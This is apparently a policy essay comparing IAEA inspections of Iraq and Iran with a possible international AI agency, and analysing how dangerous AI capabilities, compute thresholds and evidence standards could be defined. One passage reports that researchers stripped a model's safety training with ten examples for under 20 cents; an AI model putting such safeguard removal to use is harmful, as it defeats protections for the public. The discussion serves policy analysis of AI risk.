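The strongest evidence that the staff can resist a powerful government comes from Iraq. In 2002 the US government said that Saddam Hussein was rebuilding his nuclear programme. It cited aluminium tubes, supposedly for centrifuges, and documents about a purchase of uranium from Niger. Inspectors returned to Iraq that November. On 7 March 2003 ElBaradei told the Security Council that they had found "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived programme. The tubes suited a rocket that Iraq was already making, and the Niger documents were forgeries. Dick Cheney, the US vice-president, said on television that ElBaradei was wrong. The invasion began four days later. An American-led team then searched the country and concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

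Claims of independence are usually hard to check, because nobody learns what the right answer was. In this case, the US government, which had wanted the opposite answer, paid for the search that proved the inspectors right. But the inspectors had advantages they usually lack. The Security Council had given them exceptional access, backed by the threat of war, and France, Germany and Russia shared ElBaradei's doubts about the American case.

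The agency was right but not persuasive. *Implications of Strikes on Iran's Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility*, Darya Dolzikova's commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, notes that the agency had missed much of Iraq's programme in the 1980s, which hurt its standing in Washington. The agency and Washington may also have disagreed about risk. The journalist Ron Suskind reported that Cheney wanted officials to treat even a 1 per cent chance of terrorists getting a nuclear weapon as a certainty. Someone who thinks a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm would act at roughly that threshold, and could accept everything the inspectors reported and still favour an invasion.

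The United States then tried to deny ElBaradei a third term. It argued that the heads of international agencies should serve no more than two terms, and The Washington Post reported that American officials had searched intercepts of his calls with Iranian diplomats for material to use against him. No rival candidate came forward, and hardly any government supported the campaign. The United States gave up in June 2005, the Board reappointed him, and in October he and the agency won the Nobel Peace Prize. But whether he kept his job depended on governments, and the United States had removed the head of the chemical weapons agency only three years earlier.

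### What the staff found in Iran

Iran now disputes the staff's findings, the Board's votes and how other governments have used both. The findings appear in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)*, a report of 31 May 2025. It quotes the November 2024 resolution in which the Board asked for a "comprehensive and updated assessment" of undeclared nuclear material by spring 2025 at the latest. The deadline suited Britain, France and Germany, which had until October 2025 to bring back UN sanctions under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran.

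Murphy (2025), in *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran*, reported for Reuters that IAEA staff had concluded that Iran carried out secret work with undeclared material at three places, as part of a structured programme that lasted until the early 2000s. The staff also wrote that they had "no credible indication" that such a programme was still running. The Arms Control Association, in *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*, reads this as clear evidence of past violations and no evidence of a current secret programme. The staff described some of Iran's conduct as contrary to its obligations, but RUSI notes that they did not declare non-compliance.

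Iran replied within days in a note that the agency circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Iran objected mainly that the assessments came from documents and photographs supplied by Israel, which it called its arch enemy. It said the Board had closed these questions in 2015 and that the staff had devoted nine of the report's 22 pages to four locations when the Board had named only two. It also complained that the staff had included uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which the NPT does not forbid.

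The complaint about Israel should be taken seriously, since the forged Niger documents show that governments may give inspectors false evidence. But the central fact does not depend on Israel's word, because the inspectors took their own samples and found particles of processed uranium. Iran does not deny that the particles were there. It blames sabotage, but the agency's staff did not find its explanations credible.

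But Israel's information did influence where the inspectors looked. Israel never joined the NPT, so inspectors will not visit its suspected weapons sites in response to evidence from Iran. Findings can be accurate about every site inspected and still give a lopsided picture of who is hiding something. An AI agency that relied on tips from spy services, or from one company about another, would have the same problem.

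Iran's point about 2015 is weaker. The Board closed the file that December so that the nuclear deal could go ahead, even though the Director General had just reported coordinated work relevant to a bomb before the end of 2003. That vote was as political as any Iran has since complained about, and it favored Iran. Iran is partly right about the 60 per cent uranium, because inspectors were monitoring it and no rule set a limit. The staff's concern did not establish a breach, but it was reasonable because no other country without nuclear weapons was making such material.

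Some readers thought the report too gentle. The Institute for Science and International Security (2025), a Washington group very critical of Iran, pointed out that the staff called the questions about two sites "no longer outstanding", which does not mean they were resolved. Dolzikova is unconvinced by the charge that politics drove the report, because technical reports under several Directors General had raised the same concerns. Her judgement carries some weight because she had previously criticised Grossi for being too forward in ways that others could exploit.

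### The vote and the air strikes

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions and two members not voting. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against. The United States, Britain, France and Germany proposed the resolution, and the Board adopted it on the grounds that Iran had cleaned up locations and repeatedly failed to explain the uranium particles (IAEA, 2025).

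In Iran's statement to the Board that day, *Iran:the resolution is legally flawed and lacks any legitimacy*, Najafi (2025) argued that the Board had no basis for its vote because the staff had found no evidence of non-compliance or of diversion to weapons. But the Board decides whether a state is non-compliant, and Iran's failure to explain undeclared material is a plausible basis for that finding. Dolzikova allows that the charge of politicization at the Board "may technically hold some water", since Western governments had requested the report, drafted the resolution and won a divided vote.

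Israel attacked Iran the next day. The United States joined on 22 June, and together they destroyed or badly damaged Iran's main enrichment plants. Alvira (2026), in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, cites reports that Israel timed the attack to follow the resolution and used the resolution to justify war. Alvira stresses that a finding of non-compliance does not prove that a country has a secret weapons programme. Because non-compliance has no agreed definition, the term can cover both a missing explanation and a hidden bomb factory, which made the resolution easier to misuse.

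The vote almost certainly did not cause the attack. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, said he had ordered preparations in November 2024, and Israel cited its own intelligence as the reason for striking. The resolution could still have made the attack easier to defend abroad. Grossi rejected any responsibility, saying "Our reports reflect technical facts, not political judgments," according to Arab News' *Iran ‘is not and was not’ developing nuclear weapons*.

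His defence covers the report's contents better than its effects. Some critics ask why the agency restated old facts at such a dangerous moment. It did so partly because the Board had set the deadline. Delay would not have been neutral either. If the staff had withheld an accurate report because they feared a war, they would have been deciding for governments which risk was worse, and Western members would have had good reason to call that political.

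### Fifteen months before the referral

In June 2025 the Board made its finding but put off the report to the Security Council that should have followed. Governments put it off again at meetings in September and November 2025 and in March and June 2026, according to Kitsell's speech introducing the eventual referral. They wanted to give Iran time to change course.

The same speech describes the duty to report as mandatory and the referral resolution as "technical and balanced", intended only to fulfill that duty. These claims are hard to reconcile with the delays, because governments that can postpone a duty at five meetings in a row for diplomatic reasons are making a choice. The sponsors were calling a diplomatic decision technical, even though patience may well have been the right choice.

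Relations got worse in the meantime. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law in July 2025, then agreed in Cairo that September on a process for bringing inspectors back to the bombed sites. On 20 November the Board demanded full cooperation, by 19 votes to 3 with 12 abstentions. Iran responded by formally cancelling the Cairo agreement (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). This changed little in practice, because Iran had taken no steps to carry out the agreement. In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

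The Board finally reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* reports that one member could not vote because it was behind on its dues. The same 35 governments had sat on the Board the previous November, so the sponsors had gained four votes from former abstainers. Those four votes are more informative than those of Iran's allies and adversaries, which nobody expected to change. The four governments may have lost patience with Iran or given in to lobbying, but the tally does not show which.

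Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, called the resolution a "political tool". Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, complained that the same governments attack safeguarded sites, disrupt inspections and then use the disruption as a pretext. His complaint doesn't undermine the resolution's legal grounds, because the finding of non-compliance concerned uranium traces and predated the war (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). But it has some force as an explanation of the Board's timing. The sponsors argued that more time was pointless because Iran had let nobody into its nuclear facilities that summer, and the United States, one of the sponsors, had helped bomb the most important of those facilities.

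The dispute has since shifted to what counts as a technical obstacle to inspections. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that at the Board's meeting in November 2026 the four Western powers accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical reason prevented inspectors from going in. Iran's position, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), is that talks on inspections cannot resume while the American president threatens its nuclear sites. Najafi said on state television that blaming Iran reverses cause and effect (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Both sides may be right. Inspectors could probably reach the sites, and Iran has cause to fear that their findings would help someone choose targets.

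Whoever is to blame, the staff are concerned that nobody from the agency has verified Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent since June 2025. Inspectors would normally check it every month. Before the war the stock was 440.9 kilograms, which Grossi has said could be enough for 10 bombs. He gets that number by dividing the roughly 265 kilograms of uranium-235 in the stock by the significant quantity of 25 kilograms. With the lower figures that Cochran and Paine proposed in 1994, the same uranium would be enough for several times as many bombs.

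### When someone attacks a nuclear site

Iran also accuses the agency of failing to defend it. The IAEA cannot stop an attack, but its staff and members can condemn one, and they have done so unevenly.

| Attack | Response of the Director General | Response of governments |
|---|---|---|
| Israel on Osirak, Iraq, 1981 | Called it an attack on the safeguards system | The Security Council condemned it; the General Conference later rejected Israel's credentials |
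| Iraq on Bushehr, Iran, 1980s | Saw no grounds for a special Board meeting | No direct condemnation of Iraq |
| Russia on Ukrainian plants, since 2022 | Stationed experts at the Zaporizhzhia plant; avoided assigning blame | Board and General Conference resolutions against Russia's actions |
| Israel and the United States on Iran, 2025 | Condemned attacks on nuclear sites in general and urged restraint | Iran withdrew its draft resolution before a vote |

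Some of the differences have technical explanations. When Iran protested about Bushehr in 1985, Hans Blix, then Director General, replied that the reactor was unfinished and contained no fissionable material that could pose a danger. Zaporizhzhia is in a war zone and has six reactors that need constant power for cooling. A radiation expert would rank these two risks very differently. But Osirak had not started up either, and the General Conference's 1983 resolution, which Blix cited in his reply, prohibited all armed attacks on peaceful nuclear installations.

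Iran's legal position in 2025 was also weaker than Iraq's in 1981. Castelli notes that governments regarded Iraq as fully compliant when Israel bombed it, whereas the Board had found Iran non-compliant a day before the strikes. This difference may explain the milder reaction, but it doesn't justify it, because nothing in the Statute or the NPT permits a country to bomb another for non-compliance.

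Money and alliances explain much of the rest. In September 2025 Iran drafted a General Conference resolution that condemned the June attacks as illegal, then withdrew it at the last minute. Castelli cites Western diplomats who said the United States had lobbied hard against the draft and reportedly threatened to cut its contributions if it passed. The United States had made much the same threat to protect Israel in 1982.

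Grossi was more consistent than the governments. Dolzikova writes that he exasperated Ukraine by refusing to blame Russia directly for what its forces did at Zaporizhzhia, and he did not condemn Israel or the United States by name either. This approach is impartial, but Ukraine and Iran both regard it as unfair because a rule against naming the attacker does the attacker no harm.

The attacks may do more damage to inspections than the agency's choice of words. Iran's sites were under safeguards when they were bombed, and Dolzikova warns that other countries may conclude that openness helps an enemy find targets. An AI agency would collect details of the addresses, power supplies and layouts of the world's most valuable data centres, and their owners would want to know who else might see that information.

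### A Director General who wants another job

Since Argentina nominated Grossi for UN Secretary-General in November 2025, he has been reporting on disputes involving countries that can block his candidacy. A candidate needs at least nine of the 15 votes on the Security Council and no veto from a permanent member. Of the five permanent members, the United States, Britain and France sponsored the resolutions on Iran, and Russia occupies the Zaporizhzhia plant that Grossi's staff monitor.

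The General Assembly had asked candidates with jobs in the UN system to consider suspending their work, to avoid conflicts of interest. Rebeca Grynspan, a rival candidate, stepped aside as head of the UN's trade and development body. Grossi replied that the Assembly had only asked candidates to "consider" this and that his responsibilities required him to stay, according to PassBlue's *Grossi Holds On to His IAEA Job While Running for UN Boss* (2026). A former UN official told the outlet that a candidate might hesitate to be firm with Russia about Zaporizhzhia while Russia could veto his appointment. Sam Daws, who worked for an earlier Secretary-General, described Grossi as "quite a neutral, steady, international civil servant".

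Nobody has shown that Grossi's candidacy for UN Secretary-General changed a finding. The questions in the 2025 report on Iran predated the campaign by years, and the staff would have had to answer the Board's request under any Director General. But the candidacy damages trust, because each cautious or forceful statement now has a second possible motive. Iran opposed the candidacy, saying Grossi had not condemned the strikes, according to Vilches Arguello (2025), in *Iran Opposes Grossi’s UN Secretary-General Candidacy*. In October 2026, he urged Iran at the Security Council to admit inspectors, as Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported. The Council held two secret polls on the candidates that month.

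The campaign has not gone well. In the poll of 30 October Grossi came second, with nine votes of encouragement and four of discouragement, according to leaked results in Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 7th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). A month later he had seven votes of encouragement and eight of discouragement, including three from permanent members. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reported that the Council had still not chosen anyone by 4 December and that diplomats were concentrating on two other candidates. The ballots are secret, so it is impossible to tell which permanent members voted against him, or whether the agency's work was the reason.

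Barring the head of an inspectorate from seeking another international post while in office would remove this conflict with fairly little disruption, since a deputy can run the agency for a few months. The General Assembly could only ask Grossi to consider stepping aside, and the IAEA's Board left him in place.

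## Can a dangerous AI capability be defined without taking sides?

Governments agree on what uranium-235 is, even if they disagree about what counts as enrichment or how much plutonium matters. An AI agency would have no such starting point. Before its staff could test a model for a dangerous capability, someone would have to define one, and a usable definition involves seven choices.

| Choice | Kind | What evidence can settle |
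|---|---|---|
| Which harms count | Value judgement | How likely each harm is, but not how much it matters |
| How severe they must be | Value judgement | How many people an event would probably kill |
| Who the assumed attacker is | Both | How many people have a given level of skill and money |
| What the comparison is | Both | How well people do with a search engine or an older model |
| How hard testers try | Mostly empirical | How much better tools and more attempts raise the score |
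| How much evidence is enough | Value judgement | The probability of danger, but not the point at which to act |
| What restriction would cost | Both | Which uses would stop and who would lose them |

### Which harms count

Governments and companies have published several lists of the AI dangers they take most seriously. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, tells companies how to meet the safety duties in the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risk. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee updated in September 2025, gives guidance for all kinds of AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) are company policies.

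| Danger | EU code | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | SB 53 | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | No | Research only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI that escapes human control | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
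| Discrimination | Secondary | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Threats to social stability | Secondary | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Job loss | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Under the EU's code, companies should consider a "secondary" harm when they look for further risks, but they do not have to assess it for every model.

Chemical and biological weapons are the only danger on all six lists. Nuclear weapons, the reason the IAEA has inspectors, are missing from Anthropic's thresholds. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* places them among research topics that do not yet meet the company's criteria for tracking. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks either. It says it wants the policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and it deals with other harms elsewhere. That is reasonable for a company, but an agency that used the same list would be adopting the company's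 priorities.

Lists of dangerous AI capabilities can use the same word for different risks. SB 53 counts a cyberattack only if the AI carries it out without meaningful human supervision, so an attack that a gang directs at every step with a model's help falls outside the definition. The EU's code treats manipulation as a risk to democratic processes, while China's framework puts more weight on social order and national security. An official in Beijing could therefore worry about a model that writes persuasive attacks on a government, while an official in Brussels might regard those attacks as ordinary free speech.

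Manipulation has also moved on and off the lists too quickly for new evidence to explain the changes. In late 2023, OpenAI's first framework tracked persuasion. The company removed it in April 2025, saying it would rely on other rules, such as limits on using its products for political campaigning. Three months later, the EU made harmful manipulation one of four risks that companies must always assess, and Google DeepMind added it that September.

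According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI's rule was to count a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Two of these technical-sounding criteria leave out many harms. Harms that nobody has yet learned to test for are not measurable, and most harms that build up slowly are neither immediate nor irreversible. If employers used a model that turned away qualified women for ten years, the damage could be enormous, but the model would still not meet the criteria. The criteria make sense for a company deciding where to put emergency safeguards, but they would be a poor guide for a government whose main fear is unemployment.

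### How bad, and at whose hands

SB 53 covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons refers to events at least comparable to COVID-19, which the World Health Organization estimates killed about 15 million people in its first two years. The highest of these thresholds is about 300,000 times the lowest. Anthropic says its policy does not adopt any law's definition of catastrophic risk, and the company addresses SB 53's requirements in a separate document.

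Epidemiologists can estimate how many people an outbreak would kill, but their estimates do not determine whether an international agency or the national police should handle an incident with 60 deaths. A threshold set in money is no more neutral. California could absorb a billion dollars in damage fairly easily, but the same damage would exceed Tonga's annual economic output.

Whether a model counts as dangerous can depend on which attacker the evaluator assumes. In its policy, Anthropic assumes that attackers seeking existing weapons have a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. For new weapons, it assumes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, which would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists. A model that explains basic laboratory technique could help the student a great deal but the team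 hardly at all. A model that designs new toxins could help the team a great deal but hardly help the student, who would not know how to make them. Cochran and Paine's dispute with the IAEA over how much plutonium a bomb needs also depended on whether to assume a beginner or an expert.

Researchers who count science graduates and study who carried out past attacks still cannot determine whether an agency should worry more about many amateurs who might each kill dozens or about a rare expert who might kill millions.

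Agreeing on who counts as an attacker is hardest when the attacker could be a government. The definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53 excludes lawful activity by the US federal government. A US state could hardly have done otherwise, but China would not accept that exemption in an international definition unless it got one too. If every member government were exempt, the definition would in effect cover mass killing only by private groups and non-member governments, even though governments ran the largest biological weapons programmes in history.

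### Compared with what

The size of the uplift depends on what the attacker would have used instead. SB 53 excludes information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than a large AI model, so its baseline is the ordinary internet. OpenAI's threshold for helping novices with biological weapons is set relative to the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons is set relative to a world with only the best models of 2023.

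Suppose that novices succeed at some dangerous task 2 per cent of the time with a search engine, and that each new model raises the rate by 30 per cent over the one before. An agency that acts when the success rate doubles will act on the third model, at 4.4 per cent, if it compares each model with the search engine, but it will never act if it compares each model with its predecessor.

A fixed comparison catches this slow build-up, but it gets out of date. Anyone can now download models that are better than the best of 2023, so restricting a new model may do little about a danger that people can easily find elsewhere. A comparison with existing models is a better guide to what a restriction would achieve, but every developer can then excuse its own model by saying that others already pose the same danger. Anthropic's policy allows this argument but makes it harder to use. If it plays a major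 role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and an internal oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the risk report, which normally needs approval only from the chief executive and one other officer.

The choice of comparison also determines which countries face the most restrictions. If the agency compared each model with those already available, developers a few months behind the leaders could nearly always show that they had added nothing new, so restrictions would fall mainly on whichever country was ahead.

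### How hard to try, and when to stop

A model's test score depends partly on the tester's effort. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) forecast that at the beginning of 2026, models would complete 54 per cent of a standard set of software repair tasks with basic tools and prompts, and 87 per cent with the best available ones.

This choice is the most empirical of the seven because testers can measure how much each improvement in tools and prompts adds. But they have to stop making improvements at some point, and an attacker may go further. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), a paper on models that anyone can download, cites an experiment in which researchers removed a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. A tester who expects attackers to do that should test the model without its safety training.

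Companies have often argued for a model's safety by showing that it fails a hard test, since a model that fails a simplified version of an attack probably can't manage the real one. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, fewer and fewer tests can support this argument. But passing a test doesn't prove that a model could carry out a real attack. This leaves testers with wide uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous, and the verdict depends on who bears the burden of proof.

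OpenAI's assessment of its Astra model shows how much the burden of proof matters. On 7 August 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out critical capabilities. On 1 September, after more tests, *Path to Astra* said the company now believed Astra met the threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. An agency that acts when it cannot rule out a danger would have stepped in by 7 August, more than three weeks before one that waits for a positive finding. The IAEA's definition of a significant quantity follows the more cautious standard.

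In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compares two different answers that Anthropic gave in November about a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. A document dated 9 November said that the company did not consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. On 10 November Anthropic told investors in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a model and the other is about the company's research as a whole. Anthropic's policy permits this because it lets the company act on either observed or expected progress. Governments that received both statements from an international agency would still disagree about which one to act on.

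Both companies have also revised their definitions while approaching the limits. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after Astra came close to the critical level. Learning from experience is sensible, and neither revision shows bad faith. But changing a threshold as a system nears it makes it hard to convince others that the reasons are purely technical, just as it would be if an IAEA inspector changed the significant quantity while weighing plutonium.

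### What a restriction takes away

A dangerous capability is harder to ban when it also has good uses. The laboratory skills that help someone make a dangerous virus also help people make vaccines, and defenders need to be able to find security flaws in order to fix them. Anthropic therefore requires its risk reports to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally make that judgement, and their company earns money when they decide that the benefits justify the risks.

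Gomes argues that poorer countries would lose the most. Only 39 countries host public cloud computing regions, and only 30 of those offer the chips used for AI. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15 per cent. Countries without such machines can't train a leading model, but they can download one and adapt it to their own languages and institutions. A rule that stopped people from downloading capable models would take that option away, and most of the affected governments would have had little part in creating the danger.

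Gomes also thinks restriction can backfire by driving people to smuggled chips and unsupervised models. Much of the evidence comes from export controls on chips and from office workers who use chatbots their employers have banned. It shows that people get around restrictions, but not that they do so often enough to cancel the benefit. An agency could study that question, but it would still have to decide how many delayed medical tools in Kenya, for example, to accept in exchange for a slightly lower risk of a plague everywhere.

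### A trial with 153 novices

A trial in a real laboratory comes closest to measuring uplift directly. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry association called the Frontier Model Forum, suggests having novices simulate the key steps of an attack. The Forum later helped fund the largest public trial of this kind, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026).

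For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use in gene therapy. The researchers chose 77 of them at random to have access to the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 participants had only the ordinary internet. The people judging the results did not know which group each participant was in.

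The main question was how many people would complete three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four did so with AI and five without it.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| A typical task, estimated from all the tasks together | – | – | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

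A ratio of 1 means AI made no difference. The interval for the core tasks is very wide because only nine people finished them. If 66 out of every 1,000 novices succeed with the internet alone, the result is compatible with between 16 and 173 out of every 1,000 succeeding with AI. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the low rate they saw in the internet group, a trial of this size had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

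The estimate for a typical task uses more of the data and gives an 85.5 per cent probability that AI helped at all. It deserves somewhat less weight because the researchers added that analysis after low completion rates had weakened their main test. Other results also favoured the AI group, which grew cells successfully more often (68.8 against 55.3 per cent, just short of statistical significance). More of its members also completed 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. Both groups nevertheless rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

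Two reasonable bodies could adopt opposite rules based on this trial. A body that restricts models only after they have been shown to be dangerous would leave these models unrestricted. AI made no significant difference to the preregistered outcome, and more than nine in ten novices failed with or without it. The novices also did not have to do some of the hardest parts of a real attack, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

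A body that restricts models unless someone has ruled out that they give serious help would restrict these models. The trial was too small to rule out a doubling, and the participants were not ideal users of AI. They had four hours of training with it, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

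Anthropic had already taken the more cautious approach in May 2025, when it put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help novices with such weapons. The trial began a month later and included models from the same series. Its result does not show that Anthropic made a mistake, since the company had never said that such help was proven.

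The verdict also depends on how much help counts as serious. If the uncertainty around the ratio of 1.42 follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which is a common assumption for ratios, it implies roughly the following chances:

| What counts as serious help on a typical task | Chance that the mid-2025 models gave it |
|---|---|
| Any improvement | 85% |
| Success at least 1.5 times as likely | 41% |
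| Success at least twice as likely | 13% |
| Success at least three times as likely | 1% |

A body that acts when the probability of serious help reaches 10 per cent would, on the same data, restrict these models if serious help means a doubling but not if it means a tripling. The models are more than a year old, so the figures are a poor guide to current ones, but even with a new trial, someone would still have to choose what counts as serious help.

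### Counting computing power instead

A limit on computing power seems to avoid these arguments, because an inspector could check it without having an opinion about viruses. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. SB 53 starts at 10²⁶. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a data centre with 30,000 chips would need about 96 days to reach 10²⁶, and one with 3,000 would reach 10²⁵ in the same time.

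Computing power has become a poor guide to capability. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that set new performance standards, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that many recent gains came from better algorithms, so a limit of 10²⁶ on its own can miss capable models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he cited an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, as a case that had escaped regulation for this reason.

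backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, an online post, called the disclosure bad news for proposed treaties that rely on monitoring chips, and noted that the figure includes the later stages of training. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more. That is a fair caution, and it means that the limit may still catch the very top of the range. But algorithms keep improving. If they cut the necessary computing power to a third every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 10²⁵ in two years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit to catch the same capability, and each time they would have to decide which capability they wanted to catch.

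The rule is impartial in that every company faces the same number, but whoever sets the number also decides who carries the burden. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a limit of 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect his company more than most others because it believes it trains more efficiently. A proposal is more credible when it disadvantages the company making it. A limit of 10²⁶ favours developers who can do more with fewer chips. A limit of 10²⁵ could also cover firms and countries with a tenth of the hardware, unless the rule exempts small developers.

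No limit on training could prevent the removal of safeguards that Gomes describes. That removal is the change that makes a downloaded model most dangerous, but it takes so little computing power that it would stay below any threshold a regulator could plausibly set.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed another measurable limit, one based on pretraining loss. This loss shows how well a model predicts text before later training teaches it to solve problems. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but lists several drawbacks to using it as a limit. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) notes that pretraining loss does not depend on the later training. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, yet according to Radar Digital they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index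 of capability. A limit on loss alone could also encourage developers to do more later training, which carries its own risks.

Computing power can still serve as a first filter. It is easy to check, regulators can apply it before a model exists, and a company may rebut the EU's presumption for a particular model. But this filter only determines which models an agency must test, and the agency still needs to define what it is testing for.

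### A 5 per cent chance

Suppose an agency's members have settled every choice except how much evidence is enough. Testers put the chance that a new model gives serious uplift at 5 per cent, and nobody disputes the figure. Two bodies each restrict a model when the expected harm from leaving it unrestricted exceeds the expected harm from restricting it. One holds that a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, so its cutoff is 1 per cent and it restricts the model. The other holds that a missed danger is 4 times as bad, so its cutoff is 20 per cent and it leaves the model unrestricted.

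Among 100 such models, about 5 would be dangerous. If each false alarm counts as one unit of harm, restricting all 100 does 95 units of harm, because 95 would be harmless. Both bodies do the arithmetic correctly, but they weigh the release of a dangerous model differently. The cautious body counts each one as 99 units, so releasing all 100 does 5 × 99 = 495 units of harm. The other counts each one as 4, for a total of 5 × 4 = 20.

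More testing would resolve the disagreement only if it moved the estimate below 1 per cent or above 20 per cent. At 0.5 per cent both bodies would release the model, and at 30 per cent both would restrict it. If a year of better experiments raised the estimate from 5 to 12 per cent, they would still disagree.

A milder measure could lead the two bodies to agree. Suppose that safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests and fuller access for trusted researchers, prevent as much harm as a restriction does but impose a tenth of the burden. The cutoffs then fall to about 0.1 and 2.4 per cent, and at 5 per cent both bodies require the safeguards. If the safeguards prevented only half of the harm, the cautious body would go back to restricting the model, while the other would still narrowly choose the safeguards. Real safeguards also impose a burden, and Constantin puts the computing overhead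 of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. Still, a choice among several degrees of restriction should divide an agency's members less sharply than a choice between only permitting and forbidding.

### How far a narrow core would help

Defenders of an agency can reply that all these disputes concern borderline cases. Nearly everyone counts mass death as a harm, and almost every state has joined the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. An agency that tested only for help with such weapons could base its aim on existing law. A model that let a science student start a pandemic would count as dangerous at any of the severity levels on the official lists and against any of the comparisons. Both bodies in the example would restrict it once the evidence was strong.

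The agreement among the six lists is good evidence for this reply, though slightly weaker than it looks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from a research institute, notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the EU's AI Act and a similar law in New York. The rules also influence the companies. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. So Western companies and regulators did not reach the same answer independently. China's framework is a better test because it comes from a government with very different politics, and it includes both weapons and loss of human control.

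The reply therefore works well for the choice of harms, and fairly well for their severity. An agency with this narrow core would not have to decide whether discrimination is worse than disinformation. A government that worries about either can pass laws at home, but domestic laws cannot stop a plague from starting abroad. The division is imperfect because foreign AI can also put people out of work in a country that has no say over it. Governments that fear this would be paying for an agency that ignores it. They might still accept the arrangement, because they too would be protected from a plague.

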